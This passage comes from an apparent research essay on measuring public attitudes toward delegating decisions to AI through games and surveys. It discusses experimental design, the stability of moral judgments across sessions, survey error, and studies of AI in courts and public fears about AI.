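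A controlled experiment on an AI topic is perfectly feasible. For *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people either to play a language model in training or to watch a video about the history of AI. For the question of whether an AI should set a patient's treatment, a study could work like this:

1. Randomly assign people to play the hospital game, read the same facts as text, or play a similar game that has nothing to do with AI.
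2. Ask half of each group for their opinion a few weeks earlier, in a survey that covers many other subjects.
3. In the hospital game, record whether the player delegates the first case before she has seen any results, and then record every later decision.
4. Ask everyone for their opinion right after the session and again a month later.

The study would need far more participants than most of the studies described here. In *Investigating the Role of Adaptivity in Video Games for Attitude Change*, Šosvald and Kolek calculate that they need 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 0.24, the average in the meta-analysis, would take about 270 people per group, or more than 800 for the three groups above. They also plan to add a test based on response times, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire.

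A cheaper option is to ask half of the players for their opinion at the start of the game and the other half at the end. Nobody answers twice, so an earlier answer cannot influence a later one. But players who quit, as most did in the Swiss energy game, never reach the later question, so researchers would need a short game or a reward for finishing.

### Contamination or a better-informed opinion

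If such an experiment shows that a game changes opinions, one interpretation is that the game has contaminated the measure. The researcher wanted to know what people think, but recorded what they think after playing a game that almost nobody else will play. Another interpretation is that the later opinion deserves more weight because the player now knows more. Some women in the Delft pregnancy study rejected the digital twin until they had seen what it did, and it would be odd to treat their first answer as their real opinion.

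Whether the opinion before or after playing matters more depends on what the researcher wants to know. A hospital that plans to introduce an AI next month needs to know how patients will react, and most of them will arrive with the opinion they have now. A government writing rules for the next ten years has more reason to ask what people would accept once they understood the technology. But the opinion after playing is better informed only if what the player learned was true and reasonably complete.

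The plot of Echoes of Algorithm resembles a real case, in which an Amazon recruiting system learned to mark down women's applications, so students had good reason to become warier of hiring algorithms. But their answers changed most on a statement that compares algorithms with people. A system like Amazon's learns its bias from people's past hiring decisions, so the story is a poor argument for going back to human recruiters.

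The people who read about kidney exchanges learned what an exchange is, so their later opinion seems better informed. This is harder to say of the participants who saw the uncertainty display. They learned nothing about how often the predictions were right, so those who trusted the AI more afterwards had little reason to.

Researchers could test which reading fits a particular game by making two versions that are equally accurate but favour opposite sides. In one, the AI spots a tumour that the doctor missed, and in the other, the doctor spots one that the AI missed. Players would play one version, chosen at random, and give their opinion, then play the other and give their opinion again. If the groups that started with different versions disagreed after the first round but agreed after the second, their final opinions would probably reflect the facts they now shared. If they still disagreed,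 their final opinions would depend on which version they played first, and researchers would have little reason to prefer those opinions to the ones players held before the game.

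## Whether players' answers are stable and match surveys

If 15% of players change their answer to a question about medical AI after a game, the game may have changed their minds, but some of them might have answered differently even without playing. To find out how many, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice with no game in between, which measures the question's test-retest reliability.

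The most useful evidence comes from three studies of moral choices, two about which patient should receive a kidney and one about sacrificing one person to save five. None tested a game about delegating to AI. Participants judged which choice was right, not who should make it, so the results give only a rough idea of how stable players' answers about delegation would be.

### How often people change their answers

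Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants, recruited through Prolific, answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They read four or five facts about each patient, such as how many years of life a transplant would add and how many dependents the patient had. Six of the questions were repeated in every session. To make these harder to recognise, the team shuffled the order of the facts and changed which patient was on the left.

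Three of the repeated cases had an obvious answer, and participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. For each case, Boerstler and colleagues identified the patient a participant usually chose and counted how often the participant chose the other one. Someone who picked the same patient in eight of ten sessions had an instability rate of 20%.

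In the larger of two experiments, the 52 participants in the analysis departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less in the obvious cases and 12% to 14% of the time in the controversial ones. Only five of them made the same choice every time in all six cases. In the smaller experiment, with 19 participants, only one case was controversial, and participants departed from their usual choice in it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, slightly wider than these averages for individual cases.

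In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment with far more people. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of the five sessions. Each patient now had eight features. In the two easiest repeated cases, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and in the two hardest, four favoured each patient. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and were less stable when more features conflicted.

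People who return for repeated sessions are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so both kidney studies may understate how much the public's answers would vary.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, including the footbridge dilemma. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66.

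| Change in a rating after about a week (partly calculated) | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No change | 51% |
| Stronger or weaker, but on the same side | 24% |
| Onto or off the neutral midpoint | 11% |
| Across to the opposite side | 14% |

More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments. The reversed ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points, so most of these changes were more than small shifts across the midpoint. Stability also depended on the dilemma. Only 8% of participants reversed their view of a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs, while 20% reversed their view of someone who diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one.

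An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat as a replication. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average across five dilemmas, and averages are usually more stable than single answers.

The percentages in the kidney and dilemma studies also measure different things. The kidney studies measure how often people depart from their usual answer, while the dilemma study measures how often their answers differ between two sessions. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

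### Noise or a change of mind

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the instability. In the controversial kidney cases, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (in one case, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The software in the larger experiment also asked them to confirm every choice, and in the repeated cases they went back instead of confirming less than 2% of the time.

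Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the more often the participant switched between them. Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern and argue that it shows instability is not just random noise. The pattern doesn't quite show that, because a person with fixed priorities who misjudges each patient slightly, at random, would also switch most often when the patients were nearly tied.

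Keswani and colleagues have better evidence that participants' answers really changed over time. They trained a simple statistical model on each participant's answers from each session, and the models for two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants also came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of the kidney patient cases. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

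A similar analysis by Boerstler and colleagues found, more worryingly, that models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible cases, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Participants apparently agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the models were imperfect. When the team applied the method to an imaginary participant who always followed the same rules, the models from her different sessions agreed only 88% of the time. Agreement for the real participants was about eight points lower, and that gap is a fairer measure of their inconsistency.

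The dilemma study has the clearest evidence that people mostly don't reverse their answers because they have reconsidered them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time, a week after the second session. A change of mind based on reasons should usually last, but people who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse it again. Random error would produce this pattern, because someone who gives a stray answer in the second session will usually return to her normal answer in the third. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, but these people accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgments.

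Answers also don't seem to become much less stable over time. In an earlier thesis on the same project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) reanalysed answers to a questionnaire about general moral principles. Over two and a half years, people reversed 13% to 20% of their answers, depending on the principle, which is close to the 14% for dilemmas over one week. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people were different.

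Two or three sessions are too few to test Converse's "black and white" model properly, but the larger kidney experiment recorded up to 20 answers per person to each repeated case. In each controversial case, 15 to 23 participants always chose the same patient, and three or four chose each patient about half the time. The others were spread in between. This pattern fits Smith's preferred continuum better than a division into people with opinions and people without.

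### What random error does to a majority

Unstable answers are a much bigger problem for describing a person than for describing a group. Suppose that 15% of yes-or-no answers differ between two sessions, that nobody has changed their mind, and that every answer has the same chance, e, of being wrong. A person's two answers to a question differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.15, which gives an error rate of about 8%.

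Now suppose that 700 people out of 1,000 really want an AI to help choose patients' treatments.

| Invented data | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really in favour | 643 | 57 | 700 |
| Really against | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| Total | 667 | 333 | 1,000 |

The survey reports 67% support when actual support is 70%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but more supporters than opponents give a wrong answer because there are more supporters. A larger sample would not remove this three-point gap, but the survey still shows majority support. Even if each answer were wrong 14% of the time, as in the least stable kidney case, it would report 64%.

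The same data describe individuals much less reliably. Of the 333 people who said no, 57 (about one in six) are actually in favour. A game that uses a single choice to tell a player she distrusts AI would therefore often be wrong, and researchers who invite the "sceptics" for interviews would find some supporters among them.

If researchers asked everyone again, about 150 people would answer differently without having changed their minds. This is the 15% from the start of the section, so a change of that size after a game could be entirely noise. But random error would move about 75 people from yes to no and 75 from no to yes. If 120 moved one way and 30 the other, chance would be a poor explanation. A study of a game's effects should therefore report how many players moved in each direction.

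Random error also shrinks differences between groups, in this example to 1 − 2e, or about 84%, of their true size. If support for medical AI were really 20 points higher among men than women, the survey would show a gap of about 17 points. This makes real differences harder to detect in the small samples that many game studies use.

In one of Boerstler and colleagues' cases, 52.9% of choices went to Patient A, but they argue that people's inconsistency makes it hard to be sure that A was the favourite. If the inconsistency was random, however, the true majority for A was slightly larger, at about 54%. The small sample is a better reason for doubt, because with 52 participants the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way.

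Repeating a question in a game can reduce random error. If a hospital game includes three versions of a case and researchers count the player's most common answer, the chance of recording the wrong preference falls from 8% to about 2%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since a player might recognise the case and repeat her earlier answer to be consistent. The kidney researchers had the same problem, so they shuffled the patients. A game offers more ways to disguise a repeated case, such as changing the patient's name, the ward and the story around the decision.

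### Errors that everyone shares

These calculations work only because random errors go in both directions. A game feature that influences all players in the same way produces errors in one direction. Suppose only 40% of players really want an AI to choose treatments, but the AI in the game is so charming that one in five of the others says yes to it, while no supporters say no. Out of 1,000 players, 400 + 120 = 520 say yes, so a minority view looks like a majority view. The figure would still be 52% with a million players.

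If a charming AI character biases players' answers, retesting the players would not reveal the bias. They would meet the same character and many would give the same answer, so a badly biased game can have excellent test-retest reliability. Stable answers show that a game measures something consistently, but it may be measuring players' reaction to the character instead of their attitude to medical AI.

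Moral judgments do seem open to this kind of influence. In six studies with 719 people in total, *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues) found that the action people consider more moral in a sacrificial dilemma can depend on how they are asked, much as Slovic's gamblers reversed their preferences between bets. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) tested four types of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against trusting some moral judgments.

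Randomisation can turn some shared biases into noise. If participants tend to click on the patient on the left, and Patient A is always on the left, A gets extra votes. If the software shuffles the positions, the habit helps both patients equally. A game designer could likewise randomly give half the players a charming AI and the rest a dull one. The average answer across all players would still depend on the characters the designer wrote, but the difference between the two groups would show how much charm affects players' answers.

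Designers can randomise only the sources of bias they have thought of. To check for others, researchers need to compare the game's results with another measure of the same attitude.

### When choices in a game match beliefs

The best test of this kind is about sexism, not AI. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, *Understanding Congruence Between Player and Character Beliefs in Digital Games*, Bowey (2021) examined whether players' lines of dialogue reveal what they believe. Participants first filled in two established questionnaires, one about benevolent sexism (such as the idea that men should cherish and protect women) and one about how men should behave. About a week later, 151 of them played a short text story.

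The player is a knight whom a king is interviewing for the job of rescuing a princess. The king's conversation comes from the questionnaires. Bowey randomly assigned players to one of two versions. In one, the king makes a statement such as "A man always deserves the respect of his wife and children", and the player agrees or disagrees. In the other, he raises the subject and the player chooses between the questionnaire's statement and its opposite.

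The dialogue choices predicted the earlier questionnaire scores well. Together with the version people played, they explained about 45% of the variation in both benevolent sexism and beliefs about men, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. In Eternagram, the climate game, the corresponding correlation was only 0.28. The two versions of the king's conversation did not differ significantly in how well they worked. Predictions were weaker for three narrower components of benevolent sexism (19% to 24% of the variation), probably because each prediction used fewer lines of dialogue.

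This is good evidence that a game character can ask a survey question without distorting the answer. It is weaker evidence that choices in games reveal beliefs in general, because the dialogue repeats the questionnaire almost word for word, while a choice such as handing a hospital ward over to an AI is much less like filling in a questionnaire.

Bowey also asked players to indicate, on a slider from 0 to 100, whether they had made decisions as themselves or as an external character. About 73% were on the "myself" side or exactly in the middle. The other 27% leaned toward playing a character, even though the story was short and gave the knight little personality. A detailed role card for a minister or a pensioner would presumably lead more players to answer in character. Designers of games about AI could easily add the slider, since it takes only a few seconds to answer. They could then check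 whether the choices of people who played as themselves match their survey answers more closely.

An earlier study in the same thesis used a similar dialogue system to offer players moral and immoral options, but found no clear match between players' morality and that of their characters. Bowey suspected this was because moral choices in games tend to have an obvious right answer, and chose sexism for the later study because people see it more subjectively. The thesis cites a report that players of the science fiction series *Mass Effect* took the good option 92% of the time, and choices that nearly everyone makes the same way provide little information about how players differ.

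The players in the earlier study were, however, consistent within the game. In two experiments, the software used some of a player's decisions to predict her final moral profile in the game, and the predictions correlated with the actual profiles at 0.77 and 0.79. With 26 and 40 players, these figures are imprecise, but they show that a player can make consistent decisions throughout a game even if those decisions don't match her morality outside it. If players treat an AI consistently over ten simulated days, their behavior therefore may not reflect a lasting attitude.

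Games about AI could have the same problem with obvious answers. If the story's AI is a villain, the obvious choice is to refuse it power, and if it keeps saving patients, the obvious choice is to trust it. A game will probably show differences in players' attitudes better if the AI has both strengths and weaknesses and reasonable people could disagree about using it.

### A survey about AI in criminal courts

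Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, report a vignette experiment that comes closer to the question of delegation. In October and November 2021, they asked 2,864 people in the United Kingdom about an AI that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge decide on early release. Each participant read one of eight descriptions, which combined three features:

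- **Discrimination.** The developers either adjust the data or model to prevent discriminatory predictions, or make no adjustment.
- **Authority.** The judge either has to take the AI's risk score into account, or can decide whether and how far to use it.
- **Transparency.** A public institution or a private company develops the AI.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that courts should use this AI, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.24, slightly in favour. Only transparency made a significant difference, and participants preferred the AI from a public institution. Hüning and colleagues interpret this as support for public oversight. However, the description changed the owner as well as the oversight, so some participants may instead have disliked the idea of a company profiting from criminal justice. A version in which a private company publishes its code would separate the two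 explanations.

The AI's authority had no significant effect in the British survey, which is surprising because most women in the Delft pregnancy study wanted advice from an AI but few wanted it to decide. But the British survey varied the AI's authority much less. The judge made the final decision in both versions, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept an AI that decides alone. The women in Delft also saw all the levels of AI autonomy before choosing one, while each British participant read a single description and may not have noticed how much authority it gave the AI without another to compare it with.

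After giving their opinion, participants discussed the AI with two others in a seven-minute online chat. The researchers then asked whether they wanted to change their answer, and 525 of the 2,687 people who had chatted (20%) did. Overall, participants became more sceptical of the AI.

This is higher than the 14% of dilemma judgments that switched sides within a week, but the two figures are not comparable. Hüning and colleagues invited people to revise an answer, whereas a test-retest study would ask the question afresh. Their method misses anyone who would have answered differently by chance if asked again but saw no reason to revise. However, the invitation may have suggested that a change was welcome. The changes could also have come from causes other than the chat, since participants had just written down the AI's possible good and bad effects and had had more time to think.

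The make-up of the groups is better evidence that the conversation mattered. The software matched people at random, and participants were more likely to reverse their opinion if they met more people who disagreed with them. Most participants supported the AI at first, so the shift toward scepticism suggests that its opponents were more persuasive. Seven minutes of conversation with two strangers was apparently enough to shift many people's opinions about AI in courts. A multiplayer game that lets people talk before they vote would probably record different attitudes from one that has them vote first.

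The survey is hard to compare with MIT Technology Review's courtroom game or Prégent and Grinbaum's petition for AI judges, because neither has published data on players' choices. In the closest comparison, 45% of the German students who played for money chose an algorithm over human experts to assess criminal files. But only about two dozen students made that choice, and their algorithm replaced the experts, while the one in the British survey advised a judge. The British average and the German percentage therefore can't be used to confirm each other.

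The British sample was large, but it did not match the population. Two thirds of the participants were women, the average age was 34, and about half had a degree. They also answered a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of talking to an AI. A court game played today could give different results for that reason alone.

### An interactive platform with a representative sample

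Interactive formats can recruit a chosen sample instead of relying on whoever finds them online. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that collects people's fears and hopes about AI and matches them with the three "AI influencers" whose views are most similar. The researchers recruited 330 people in the United States through Prolific, choosing them to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The match is a reward much like the Moral Machine's results page, but it was not what drew these participants.

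The influencers were the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI, including company founders, researchers, politicians and artists. Moreira and colleagues report that the public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influencers saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Younger influencers, academics and those who were not billionaires had more in common with the public. Influencers who were women or people of color often had different views from the women and people of color in the public sample.

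Some of this contrast may come from how the two groups expressed their views. Members of the public answered anonymously on the platform. The influencers never used it. They had spoken publicly, under their own names, in interviews with *Time*, and three of the researchers sorted the views in those interviews into hopes and fears. *Time*'s journalists had adapted the interviews to each person's achievements, so someone who works on AI policy would naturally have talked about regulation.

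Moreira and colleagues go further and suggest that influencers emphasise regulation to deflect attention from their interest in making money. That may be true of some, but published interviews cannot establish people's motives. Asking the influencers to use the platform anonymously would make the comparison fairer, though many would probably be too busy.

The platform also cannot show how much authority people would give an AI. A person might fear that AI will get out of control but still let it read her X-rays, or hope that it will cure diseases but want a doctor to approve every prescription. The platform's results are most useful for finding subjects to include in a game about delegation.

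### Asking players a question from a poll

When a game and a poll disagree, as Detroit's survey and Pew's did about robot surgery, they usually differ in several ways at once, and comparing only their totals cannot show which differences caused the disagreement.

A game could separate some of the reasons its results might differ from a survey's by including a question from a recent poll, word for word. A hospital game could ask a random half of its American players Pew's 2026 question about AI in diagnosis and treatment before they started. If 60% of them were comfortable, compared with 30% in the poll, the researchers would know that the game had attracted unusually enthusiastic people, regardless of what they later did in the game. Adjusting for age, sex and education would show how much of the gap comes from those characteristics. The rest would come from differences that are harder to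 measure, such as an interest in technology.

Half the players could answer Pew's question before playing and the other half afterward, to show the effect of the game on their answers. The researchers could also link each player's answer to their choices in the game, as the Swiss energy game study did with its survey. If players who said they were uncomfortable in response to Pew's question still gave the simulated AI most of their patients, the game would be measuring something other than the attitude measured in the poll.

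Matching games to surveys takes more care in transport, because the Moral Machine can't be compared with a poll about whether people would ride in a driverless car. A closer match would be a game in which players decide whether to take a driverless taxi across town, followed by the poll's question about whether they would ride in one in real life. Researchers should also ask players whether they have ever ridden in one.

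A game about government should specify the decision and who can overrule the AI. A poll about "AI in government" could make people think of anything from a chatbot that answers tax questions to a system that refuses welfare claims. A player who lets an AI sort a city's mail but not its asylum applications would have no single answer to such a poll, so her choices in the game might be stable and still seem to contradict her poll response.
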